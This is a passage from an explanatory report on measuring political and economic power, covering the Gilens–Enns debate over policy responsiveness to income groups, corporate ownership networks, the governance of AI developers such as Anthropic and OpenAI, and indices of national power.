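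A reader gave an example in a comment on *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?*, a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman about Enns's article. Suppose the poor and the rich support four policies at 20/20, 30/70, 70/30 and 80/80 percent, and the two groups have equal influence, so that each policy's chance of adoption is the average of the two figures. The chances are then 20%, 50%, 50% and 80%. Gilens's rule drops the first and last policies because the groups agree on them. The remaining two each have a 50% chance, although one is supported by 30% of the poor and 70% of the rich, and the other by 70% of the poor and 30% of the rich. Neither group therefore appears to have any influence.

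If the government in this example followed only the rich, the result would also be wrong, because the poor would seem to have negative influence when they had none. The policy with 30% support among the poor would have a 70% chance of being adopted, and the policy with 70% support would have a 30% chance.

This example shows how influence can disappear from the data, but in Gilens's results only the influence of the poor disappeared. Enns attributes the difference to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each of two sets of data disappears or reverses when a researcher combines them. The two sets here are policies the affluent like more than the poor do and policies they like less. Four invented policies, each with a 20-point gap, show how this works.

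| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 30% |

The affluent support policies A and B more than the poor do, and the poor support C and D more than the affluent do. Both groups prefer B to A and D to C, and the preferred policy in each pair is more likely to be adopted. Within each pair, then, adoption becomes more likely as support among the poor rises. But across all four policies, the average chance of adoption is 30% whether the poor's support is 30%, 50% or 70%. As support among the affluent rises, the average chance climbs from 20% to 30% to 40%. The line for the poor is flat because A and B have a chance ten points higher than C and D at the same average level of support, but have less support among the poor.

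Gilens's data have the same structure. Policies that the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass, and there were more of them. Keeping only policies with a gap of at least ten points between the two groups makes the distortion worse because it moves the two sets of policies further apart in their support among the poor. That support cannot exceed 90% for the policies the affluent prefer or fall below 10% for those the poor prefer.

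Enns tested this explanation in three ways. First, he simulated 1,000 datasets in which support from the poor and the affluent had equal weight, and applied Gilens's method to them. Second, he matched real policies across the two sets so that both had the same distribution of support, and dropped those without a match. Third, he kept all 723 policies but gave each set its own intercept.

| Analysis | Slope for the poor | Slope for the affluent |
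|---|---|---|
| Gilens, all policies | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Gilens, gaps above ten points | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Simulated data with equal weights, Gilens's method | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Real data, matched | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Real data, separate intercepts | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The simulation gave the two groups' support equal weight and still reproduced Gilens's finding almost exactly. The other two tests removed most of the difference between the slopes or reversed it. The slope of 0.02 is therefore not evidence that the government ignored the poor.

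The method gives equally odd results for other groups. Two studies of men and women applied it to versions of Gilens's data. One found essentially no relationship between women's preferences and policy, and the other found a negative one. Women are more than half of the population and vote at higher rates than men, so it is hard to believe that politicians ignored them altogether. When Enns applied the method to party supporters, he found no sign that policy responded to Democrats or independents over more than two decades. Any of these surprising results could be right, but getting three of them from the same method is a good reason to suspect it.

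The corrected slopes do not prove that the poor and the affluent had equal influence, because the corrected method gives about the same answer whichever group has the influence. Enns ran further simulations in which only the affluent mattered, and after matching, the estimates were 0.31 for the poor and 0.32 for the affluent. When only the poor mattered, both estimates were 0.31. The estimates are similar because the two groups' preferences move together even on policies with a gap between them. In the 723 real policies, the correlation between the preferences of the poor and the affluent was 0.60.

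### The difference that remains

After Enns's correction, the intercepts still differ greatly. He estimates that a policy supported by 50% of the poor had about a 45% chance of adoption if the affluent supported it more than the poor did, and about a 20% chance if the affluent supported it less.

Gelman asked Enns about this. Gelman accepted the point about Simpson's paradox but doubted that it changed the political conclusion much, since saying that policies the affluent prefer are more likely to be adopted sounds close to what most people had taken from Gilens. He also suggested that readers had always understood "politicians listen to rich people" as a relative claim.

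Enns answered that researchers had made claims about the slope, and that many people had taken "no influence" literally. He also argued that the higher intercept may not benefit the affluent at all. For example, 17% of the affluent supported a cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, and the same share supported a larger defence budget. In the model, the Medicare cut has the better chance of being adopted because only 6% of the poor supported it, compared with 30% for the defence increase. But 83% of the affluent did not support the cut, so it is hard to see how its better chance helped them.

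That objection is reasonable if the question is whether the affluent gain. The pattern looks worse for the poor, because policies that appealed especially to them did badly, whatever the cause. For example, ending a tax penalty on married couples and helping students who could not afford college each had 81% support among the affluent, while 52% of the poor supported the first and 94% supported the second. The model predicts that the tax change was more likely to be adopted. A policy with 50% support among the affluent had about a 38% chance of adoption if the poor liked it less than the affluent did, and a 24% chance if they liked it more.

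How to describe this depends on what the intercept represents. If politicians favoured policies because the affluent liked them more than the poor did, the affluent would have more influence. Enns's simulation of "equal" influence would then contain an advantage for them, because he built the higher intercept into it. Enns thinks this is implausible, because politicians rarely know how support differs by income and would be more likely to look for policies with broad appeal. He suggests that business groups, the very rich, a bias towards the status quo or politicians' own views could make some policies easier to pass, and that the affluent may be closer to those views. That seems more likely, but nobody has shown which of these is responsible.

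Gelman added an example of how such a pattern could arise even if politicians gave richer voters no special attention. He had earlier found that the political differences between Republican and Democratic states matched the views of their richer voters much better than those of their poorer voters. In such a country, politicians' positions would match richer voters' opinions anyway.

Enns thanks Gilens for commenting on a draft of the article, but neither Gilens nor Page appears to have published a reply. The exchange with Gelman leaves the claim of zero influence unsupported but does not settle whether influence is unequal.

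### Billionaires and missing issues

None of these figures measures the influence of the very rich. Enns puts the 90th percentile of household income in 2022 at $155,400, which two experienced state schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn between them. National surveys reach too few multimillionaires for researchers to draw conclusions about them. Page and Gilens wrote in 2017 that they suspected a small group of truly wealthy people had much of the influence they had detected, but they could not test this with their data.

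A survey of very wealthy people in the Chicago area, whose median wealth was $7.5 million, gives some idea of how their views differ. Across 66 policy questions, the correlation between their preferences and the general public's was 0.67. Enns uses this to show that the affluent are a poor substitute for the very rich. If the middle has a correlation of 0.94 with the affluent and 0.67 with the very rich, then the correlation between the affluent and the very rich can be at most

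0.94 × 0.67 + √((1 − 0.94²)(1 − 0.67²)) ≈ 0.88.

The affluent therefore have more in common with the middle than with the very rich. The calculation is rough, since it combines surveys that asked different questions and treats the public's views as those of the middle. But only a large error would overturn the conclusion.

The very rich may still help explain the intercepts. Gilens wrote in 2012 that the limited evidence suggested their views differed from those of the middle and the poor in the same direction as the views of the affluent, but were somewhat more extreme. If so, when the affluent liked a policy more than the poor did, the very rich would often like it even more. The influence of the very rich could then make such policies more likely to pass, and a study without data on the very rich would show only that the affluent seemed to get the policies they wanted. Testing this would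 require data on the views of the very rich about many of the same policies.

Polls also leave out issues that nobody has raised. Pollsters mostly ask about proposals that politicians and journalists are already discussing, so agenda control can keep an issue out of the data. In *Preferences Are Overrated*, the political scientist Barbara Sinclair objected to Gilens's finding that the less well-off had no more influence under Democratic governments than under Republican ones. She argued that the finding applied only to issues on which someone had taken a poll, and that people can have serious interests at stake even when they are poorly informed. A study that compares opinions with outcomes would miss both a proposal that donors quietly discouraged and a harmful rule that few voters had heard of.

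This selection could bias the results in either direction. If wealthy people keep some popular proposals from being discussed, the remaining poll questions will make influence look more equal than it is. But pollsters like contentious subjects, so income groups may disagree more often on the questions asked than on policy in general.

### Europe and the wider literature

Researchers have repeated Gilens's design in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, and have generally found that policy follows the affluent more closely than the poor. The similar results across countries with different parties and electoral systems do not resolve Enns's objection, because analyses of all four have kept only policies with a gap in support between income groups, which is the design he disputes. Nobody seems to have applied all of his tests to the European data. The fault may matter less there, because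 its size depends on which policies pollsters asked about and how often each kind passed.

Other studies, including some that compare welfare policies across rich democracies, keep all the policies and use the gap itself to predict adoption. This creates a different problem. If the model is

chance of adoption = α + b × (affluent support − poor support),

then b is the slope for the affluent and −b is the slope for the poor. The two must have opposite signs, whatever the government does. A researcher can avoid this by adding the poor's support as a separate term with coefficient c. The slope for the poor is then c − b, but the model is now just the one with both groups in it, written differently, and the problem of correlated preferences returns.

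*Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (Elkjær and Klitgaard 2021) reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 American and international studies. In comparisons of high- and low-income groups, policy followed the rich more closely in about two-thirds of cases and the poor more closely in 12%. The most common result, found in 32% of cases, was that policy followed the rich and went against the poor.

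That result depended heavily on the choice of model. Elkjær and Klitgaard estimated that a study had an 8% chance of finding it when analysing each income group separately and a 59% chance when putting several groups into one model. The result is also surprising, because rich and poor mostly want the same things. A model that includes several groups with highly correlated preferences could easily produce it by mistake.

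The choice of model does not fully explain why studies find that policy favours the rich, since about two-thirds of findings favoured them over the poor even when studies analysed each group separately. Some of this gap could come from measurement error. People on higher incomes tend to know more about politics, so surveys may record their preferences more accurately, and random error in poor people's answers would make the link between their preferences and policy look weaker than it is. The gap could also mean that the rich have more influence.

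Studies outside the United States found that policy followed the rich and opposed the poor in about seven out of ten cases, compared with three out of ten in American studies. This is puzzling because the countries outside the United States had stronger unions, higher turnout and less private money in politics. Elkjær and Klitgaard think the similar pattern across such different countries suggests a general cause, possibly differences in political information. The international studies more often put several groups into one model, which probably explains part of the contrast with the American results.

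Studies with other designs have found less inequality. Work on California compared state legislators' votes on 77 issues with how people in the richest and poorest neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals. It did not find that lower income meant less representation. This method uses real votes but covers only issues that reached the ballot. Elkjær and Torben Iversen found that in 21 rich democracies, short-term changes in social spending followed the preferences of the rich, while its long-run level followed those of the middle class. A study's conclusions about a country can therefore depend on whether it examines changes or levels.

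A simpler test is to count who wins when majorities of two groups are on opposite sides. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien did this in 2017 with Gilens's data. Middle-income and affluent majorities disagreed on only about one policy in ten. On those policies, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. With fewer than 200 such policies, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. One would expect a near tie if the two groups had equal influence, but also if neither had any and other people made the decisions. The result counts against the idea that the affluent nearly always win, but it does not show that the middle-income group has power.

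### The public as a whole

The preferences of different income groups are too alike to separate in these data, but those of the public as a whole are easier to distinguish from the positions of organised interests. The correlation between public support and the positions of business groups was −0.07. Enns included the positions of the public, business groups and mass-membership groups in one model of all 1,779 policies. With each measure scaled from 0 to 1, the coefficients were 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. All three were statistically significant, but the difference between the public and business coefficients was not.

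This is the most secure result from Gilens's data, and it agrees with a large body of earlier research that finds a link between opinion and policy. But *Democracy's Denominator* (Barabas, 2016), which examined a wider range of issues on the national agenda, found little or no relationship between public opinion and policy, and a negative one on prominent issues that attracted media attention. Polls tend to cover the issues on which politicians have the most reason to heed voters, so Gilens's data may make the government look more responsive than it generally is.

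Even when policy follows the preferences of the general public, ordinary people may not be the cause. The public's preferences had a correlation of 0.95 with those of both the affluent and the poor, so a government that listened only to the affluent would produce much the same result. Politicians can also persuade voters to support what they already plan to do. This is again the problem of Dahl's "chameleon" senator, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Enns recommends other methods, such as field experiments, studies that send officials similar requests from different kinds of people, and research that links campaign donations to what legislators do.

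The evidence so far suggests that the American public as a whole has some influence on the issues that pollsters ask about, but there is no reliable estimate of how that influence is divided by income. It falls well short of control, since Gilens and Page found that policy changes favoured by 80% of the public happened less than half the time.

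## Ownership data and company charters: who controls large firms

Many decisions that affect millions of people never come before a government. A large company can close a factory, change what a billion people see on their phones or release a powerful AI system without consulting voters. Its shareholders, who usually have one vote per share, elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Company registers and stock market filings show who owns the shares, so researchers can work out which shareholders could outvote the rest, without guessing at anyone's preferences. This is difficult because many of a large firm's shareholders are themselves firms, with shareholders of their own.

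### Chains of shareholdings

Suppose a founder owns 51% of firm A, A owns 51% of firm B, and B owns 51% of firm C, a manufacturer worth $10 billion. A and B own nothing else. The founder can choose A's board, which decides how A votes its shares in B. B's board in turn decides how B votes its shares in C. The founder can therefore choose the board of C, but the founder's share of C's profits is only

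0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 13%.

The founder's stake is worth about $1.3 billion. Other investors own the remaining $8.7 billion but cannot outvote the founder at any level. Adding one more firm to the chain would cut the founder's stake to about 7% without weakening the founder's control.

Business groups with this shape are called pyramids. *Misalignment Under the Radar* lists them among nine ways for insiders to hold more power than their economic stake would give them, without issuing a class of shares with extra votes. Others include caps on the number of votes one shareholder may cast, and irrevocable proxies, which let insiders vote employees' shares. A list of shareholders and their stakes would miss several of these, so ownership data are an incomplete guide even to formal authority.

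Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, traced chains of ownership across the world economy. They picked out 43,060 transnational corporations from Orbis, a commercial database that in 2007 covered about 30 million companies and other economic actors, and followed every chain leading to or from them. The network had 600,508 firms and shareholders and about a million ownership links.

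They then estimated how much business each shareholder could control, using a firm's operating revenue as its value. If C(i, j) is shareholder i's control over firm j, and v(j) is the firm's revenue, then

network control of i = Σ C(i, j) × [v(j) + network control of j].

In the simplest version, C is 1 for a majority shareholder and 0 for everyone else. In the pyramid above, B's network control equals firm C's revenue. A and the founder have the same score as B because each controls the next firm down.

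This calculation fails when shareholdings are circular. If two firms each own 51% of the other, each firm's score includes the other's score, which includes its own, and the total grows without limit. Vitali and colleagues developed a correction for this double counting. They also repeated the analysis with rules that leave minority shareholders some control, and found similar concentration.

About 0.6% of shareholders, 737 in total, held 80% of the control over the value of all transnational corporations. Revenue was much less concentrated, with the top 4.35% of actors accounting for 80% of it. The network also had a core of about 1,300 firms, each of which owned shares in all the others, either directly or through other firms. About three-quarters of the firms in the core were financial firms. Together, core firms owned about three-quarters of one another's shares. A group of 147 transnational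 corporations within the core held nearly 40% of the control over all transnational corporations.

Vitali and colleagues called the top holders in the core an economic "super-entity", which suggests a single actor with its own aims, but they noted that no study had established whether it had ever acted as a bloc. The core may have formed without anyone planning it. *Spontaneous Centralization of Control in a Network of Company Ownerships* (2013) lists reasons firms buy shares in one another, including speculation, managers' wish for more power, and collusion. Its model produces a similar core from the simple rule that firms with more control have more money to buy more shares.

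### Asset managers

The main objection to the "super-entity" is that many financial firms in the core held shares for other people. Barclays ranked first among the top holders, probably largely because it then owned one of the world's largest managers of index funds, which it sold to BlackRock in 2009. An index fund buys every share in an index, so its manager cannot simply sell the shares of a company whose management it dislikes. The fund manager usually casts the votes, while savers receive the returns. The top 50 also included Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt in 2008, so a high rank did not show that a firm could steer the economy or even secure its own survival.

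Vitali and colleagues reply that some financial institutions do seek control, and that the top holders could at least exert it by voting or in private talks. That is true, but the ability to exert control counts as control only if the actor will use it.

Voting records suggest that the largest asset managers rarely vote against a company's management. *Hidden Power of the Big Three?* (Fichtner, Heemskerk and Garcia-Bernardo, 2017) found that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street were together the largest shareholder in 88% of the firms in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each of the three coordinated the votes of its own funds but generally supported management, except in some director elections. By its own figures, BlackRock backed 47% of shareholder proposals on environmental and social issues in the year to June 2021 and only about 4% in the year to June 2024. Since 2022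 it has let some clients choose how to vote their shares.

When the big asset managers oppose a board, they can decide the outcome. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment firm that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, nominated four candidates for the oil company's board. Three of them won seats after BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each supported some of the four. Engine No. 1 controlled the agenda by starting the contest and choosing the candidates, but the three managers had the votes.

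A record of votes supporting management is also hard to interpret. Executives may drop a plan after a private meeting with a large shareholder, and the votes would then show only agreement. The same problem arises with Mayor Lee's commission in New Haven.

### Ultimate controllers and intermediaries

*Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ways of measuring power in networks. It distinguishes ultimate controllers, who make the decisions at the end of an ownership chain, from intermediaries, who pass control along or combine scattered stakes into a large one. In the pyramid, the founder is the ultimate controller, and A and B are intermediaries. The paper also treats large asset managers as intermediaries.

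Measures of network power can disagree about who is powerful even in a simple case. Suppose a family owns 60% of a fund manager, and the manager owns 30% of each of ten companies. Each company also has seven other shareholders, who own 10% each and hold shares in no other company.

| Measure | Result in the example | Rating for finding ultimate controllers | Rating for finding intermediaries |
|---|---|---|---|
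| Number of ownership links | The manager ranks first, with 11 | Poor | Poor |
| Network control, 50% threshold | The family controls the manager, and nobody controls the ten companies | Good | Fair |
| Chain of stakes above 20% | The family controls all ten companies | Not rated | Not rated |
| Shapley-Shubik index | The manager has 37.5% of the power in each company, and the other shareholders have 8.9% each | Fair | Poor |

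Abeltino and colleagues based their ratings on theory and the literature. They did not test the measures on firms whose real controllers were known, so the ratings are informed opinions.

The majority threshold produces the oddest result in the table, because a shareholder with 30% of the votes will often prevail over seven who have 10% each. Abeltino and colleagues criticise the method of Vitali and colleagues because fixed thresholds treat minority shareholders as powerless. This criticism applies to the simple threshold rule, but it does less to weaken the finding that control is concentrated, which also held under the other rules.

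Newer methods combine voting power with chains of ownership. The Network Power Flow, which Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki introduced in 2023, puts each company's shareholders in random order and finds the one whose votes complete a majority. It then traces control through the network and records how much passes through each intermediary. Abeltino and colleagues rate the Network Power Flow excellent for finding intermediaries, and a related measure, the Network Power Index, excellent for finding ultimate controllers but only fair for intermediaries. Both measures assume that coalitions form at random, a weakness shared by the voting power indices for councils and parliaments.

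Abeltino and colleagues also cite 2018 work by Brancaccio and colleagues, who found that fewer than 2% of shareholders controlled more than 80% of the capital of the world's listed companies. The concentration of corporate votes therefore seems well established. Lists of the most powerful firms are less reliable, because they depend on whether the researcher looked for ultimate controllers or intermediaries.

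### Anthropic's founders and its trust

A company's charter can separate votes from shares altogether. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of shares:

- Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each.
- A single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. It belongs to Founder LLC, a company of Anthropic's seven co-founders.
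- Class T gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, the right to elect and remove a majority of the directors.
- Class N, for strategic business partners, has no general voting rights.
- Class E gives employees other than the founders votes on a few matters.

An investor who bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the votes and still could not pass or block anything by simple majority. The Class F share is enough to decide any such vote, so it has a voting power of 1 on both the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices. Every other share has a voting power of zero, like Luxembourg's vote in the early European Economic Community. Issuing more Class A shares would not help outside investors, because the Class F share would still have 50.1% of the votes.

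According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder would hold about 3.2% of the Class A stock after the sale, which carries 1.6% of the total votes. All seven founders and the Class F share would then have about 61% of the votes. That would be enough to pass a decision that needs a simple majority. If a decision needed two-thirds, the founders could still block it, but they would need allies to pass it.

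The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the founders decides how Founder LLC votes. Any four of the seven can therefore settle a general shareholder vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair, have one vote each, so they need two more founders even when they agree. Any four founders together own about 13% of the Class A stock, about the same economic stake as the founder at the top of the pyramid has in firm C.

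Fewer people could end up directing the Class F share. A founder loses their place in Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being dismissed for cause. The share starts to expire only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain, so if three remained, two of them could direct it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that after the share expires, the board will split into three groups of directors with three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

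The founders have less authority over the board. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the Class F and Class A shareholders elect the other three, so in practice the founders choose those three. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, but it could replace its four directors with people willing to do so, and those four would be a majority of the board. The founders could therefore lose the decision about who runs the company even if they won every general shareholder vote.

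The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so its authority is secure only while either group is unwilling to do so. Mowshowitz also doubts that the trustees, who include the former central banker Ben Bernanke, would act as an AI safety body, and expects them to focus on good corporate governance.

### OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta

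OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (October 2025) that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation would control its business arm while owning about 26% of it. The foundation has formal authority to appoint and remove all the directors of the business. Its safety and security committee can also halt the release of a model, a more direct power than any Anthropic's trust has.

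A board can have the formal authority to make a decision and still be pressured into reversing it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. As TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts, Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff pressed the board to take him back. Altman returned five days later, and two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him resigned. Microsoft and the staff had no votes on the board, but they had leverage because the staff could leave and Microsoft could hire them.

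Anthropic's general counsel at the time, Brian Israel, assured investors and clients that this could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with the company while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that it could (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). Hadfield's answer seems safer, because a charter can deny investors a vote but cannot make engineers stay or oblige a partner to offer new contracts. Google and Amazon hold non-voting Class N shares in Anthropic, but their influence probably comes more from supplying computing power than from owning shares. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses all the capacity.

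Google's parent company, Alphabet, has no special body for decisions about AI. Its annual reports describe three classes of stock, with ten votes, one vote and no votes per share. In 2025 the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin each had roughly a quarter of the votes, and together they had slightly more than half, enough to outvote all other shareholders when they agreed. If they disagreed, neither could win without support from other shareholders, so Alphabet's investors have some voting power that Anthropic's lack.

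Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has the simplest arrangement. According to its 2025 filings, Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes, mostly through shares with ten votes each, so he can elect every director without other shareholders' support. Meta still faced pressure from outside the company. The Straits Times reported that Meta for years resisted shareholders who raised child safety at its annual meetings, and that in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue.

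### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved its security and the alignment of its models. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that it would continue if progress on safety was unsatisfactory.

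A chief executive would normally have the authority to move a training run, but Amodei's announcement does not show whether he decided alone, with the other founders or with the board. Anthropic seems to have made the decision before it had public shareholders. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the share prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a recent decision to delay pretraining by more than a month to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

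The four directors elected by the trust could together have overruled Amodei, because the board decides by majority vote. If they had refused, the trust could have replaced them. The founders could not have used the Class F share to force a decision on the board, since that share decides only three seats. Public shareholders had no vote that could change the decision. They would also have struggled to argue in court that the board must put profit first, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people and the company's stated mission.

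Investors could still have made the delay costly by selling their shares, but the price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is poor evidence that they approved, because MSCI, which compiles stock market indices, was adding Anthropic to its global indices at the close of trading that day, and index funds had to buy the shares whatever Amodei said. Anthropic could probably have withstood a fall in its share price anyway. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and raised another $81 billion when it went public.

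Rival developers probably did more than investors to limit the delay. Amodei says the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and Chinese models are seldom more than six to twelve months behind theirs. He wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back a model called Mythos from February to June. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as presenting the use of AI to build better AI as something Anthropic must do to avoid losing to its rivals. A one-year delay would therefore have been much harder to choose than a six-week one. Anthropic also kept selling its current products, and had released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November.

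The US government did not order the delay. Amodei used the announcement to call for laws that would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had also improved. Existing law mainly affected what Anthropic told investors. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did delay something. It objects that no outsider saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough.

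If Anthropic wanted more time to secure its own systems, it had control, because it could set that goal and reach it reliably. It had only influence over whether the industry slowed down. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence encourages other companies to race too, which would work against a slowdown.

The effect on Anthropic's own progress may also be small. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, if Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year, the other 46 weeks would still bring as much improvement as about 92 weeks at the old pace.

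### What outside assessors can do

METR could make this estimate because Anthropic had let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

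None of these assessors can veto a training run or a model's release, but they have influence because directors, trustees, employees, customers and legislators may act on what they publish. They could also answer part of Tech Trenches' complaint, since someone with an employee's access should be able to tell whether pretraining had started, though judging whether the security work was finished would be harder.

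The assessors' influence depends on a company's willingness to admit them and on how much it redacts. A developer embarrassed by a report could narrow the scope of the next agreement. Amodei has proposed legislation under which evaluators with employee-like access would assess AI companies' safety practices. This would make it harder for a developer to turn assessors away, though it would not give them a veto.

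## Indicators of national power and dependence between states

Only a government with authority over AI developers could pass a law forcing them to admit evaluators, and in most cases that government is the United States or China. Governments can also ban exports, close markets and fight wars, and some can do far more of this than others. Political scientists have tried to measure this difference since the 1960s, mostly by adding up each state's resources.

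### Two ways to rank states

The most widely used measure is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which comes from Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a dataset covering 1816 to 2022. It is an average of six shares:

CINC = (p + u + s + e + x + m) / 6,

where the letters are a state's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military expenditure and military personnel. A state with a score of 1 would have all the people, steel and soldiers in the world. The highest score on record belongs to the United States in 1945, according to peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, the documentation for a software package that uses the data.

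China had overtaken the United States by 2007, with a score of 0.199 against 0.142. A rough calculation for 2024, using standard international statistics and rounded shares, puts China further ahead.

| Share of world total, 2024 | United States | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 4% | 17% | 2% |
| Urban population | 6% | 20% | 2% |
| Steel production | 4% | 53% | 4% |
| Energy consumption | 15% | 27% | 3% |
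| Military expenditure | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Military personnel | 6% | 10% | 1% |
| Average (approximate CINC) | 12% | 23% | 2% |

Steel accounts for about 8 of the 11 percentage points in the gap between China and the United States. Steel was a sensible sign of military potential in 1916, but it is hard to see why it should count as much as military spending today. The scores are also sensitive to mistakes. When Correlates of War corrected a single typing error in the number of Russian soldiers in 2000, Russia's score for that year fell from 0.11 to 0.05.

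The political scientist Michael Beckley objects to the whole approach of adding up gross resources. Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), argues that a country's liabilities should be subtracted from its assets. A billion people produce a lot, but they also have to be fed, policed and defended, and a poor country may have little left over to use abroad. Beckley's proxy for what is left is

net resources = GDP × GDP per person,

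which is the same as GDP squared divided by population.

The result depends on how one converts currencies. Market exchange rates measure what a country can buy abroad, while purchasing power parity (PPP) adjusts for lower prices at home. In International Monetary Fund projections for 2026, compiled by Statistics Times (2026), the American economy is $11.2 trillion larger than China's at market rates but $11.7 trillion smaller at PPP. The table uses both conversions, with the United States set to 100.

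| Measure | United States | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINC (rough, 2024) | 100 | 190 | 20 |
| GDP, market rates | 100 | 65 | 14 |
| GDP, PPP | 100 | 137 | 22 |
| GDP × GDP per person, market rates | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| GDP × GDP per person, PPP | 100 | 46 | 13 |

China has between a tenth of American power and nearly twice as much, depending on the measure. Japan scores about a tenth as high as China on CINC and about half as high on Beckley's measure at market exchange rates. Using such data, Lind (2024) argues that China's rise has made the world bipolar, whereas Beckley argues that gross figures hide an American lead.

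At market exchange rates, Singapore scores about seven times as high as Indonesia on Beckley's measure, because its GDP per person is 18 times as high. Yet if Singapore acquired Indonesia's entire economy and population, the combined state would score only about a quarter of what Singapore scores alone. Dividing by population is a reasonable way to account for the cost of governing poor people, but it clearly overcorrects here. Using PPP figures reduces the problem.

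### Resources and the outcomes of wars

Beckley tested the measures against long rivalries between great powers and the results of wars and disputes over about two centuries. GDP multiplied by GDP per person identified the winners more often than GDP or CINC did. For example, by the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, China's GDP in 1870 was nearly twice Britain's, but Britain scored about three times as high as China on the combined measure and had already won two wars against it.

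Beckley's measure fits the earlier war, the First Opium War, less closely. On the same estimates, Britain and China had about equal net resources in 1850, eight years after Britain won. The measure would not have predicted a British victory, but it still does much better than GDP, which would have favoured China by four to one.

Tests of this kind also use a skewed sample. A weak state that expects to lose will usually give way before any fighting, so the strong state's easiest successes are missing from the data. Most recorded disputes short of war also end without a clear winner, so the comparison depends on a minority of cases.

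The American war in Afghanistan is a good example of a state having vast resources but not control. The United States, whose economy was about a thousand times as large as Afghanistan's, drove the Taliban from power in 2001 and spent 20 years trying to build a government that could keep them out. The Taliban retook Kabul on 15 August 2021, before the last American troops had left. The United States had enormous influence, since the Taliban would probably have stayed in power throughout if it had not invaded. But it did not have control, because it could not reliably achieve its goal.

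Two of the conditions for control were missing. The United States relied on an Afghan army that did not share its goal, because the soldiers were often unpaid and the commanders had their own interests. It was also unwilling to use most of its capacity. Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that large states lose small wars because the weaker side is fighting for survival and the stronger side is not. Ivan Arreguín-Toft later counted wars in which one side had at least ten times the other's resources. He found that the weaker side won about 12% of them in the first half of the nineteenth century and 55% between 1950 and 1998. Anyone using an index based on population and armies to predict the winner would have been wrong in more than half of the wars in the later period.

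### Dependence as a source of power

Totals also don't show which states depend on which. Abeltino and colleagues give the example of a country that used to trade with two partners and now trades with only one. Its total trade may be unchanged, but the remaining partner can do it far more harm.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a few states come to hold this kind of power over many others. Newcomers to networks of finance, communication and supply tend to connect to the places that already have the most connections, so most of the traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can collect information from the traffic (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from the network (the chokepoint effect). To do either, it needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies running the hub, which not all states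 have.

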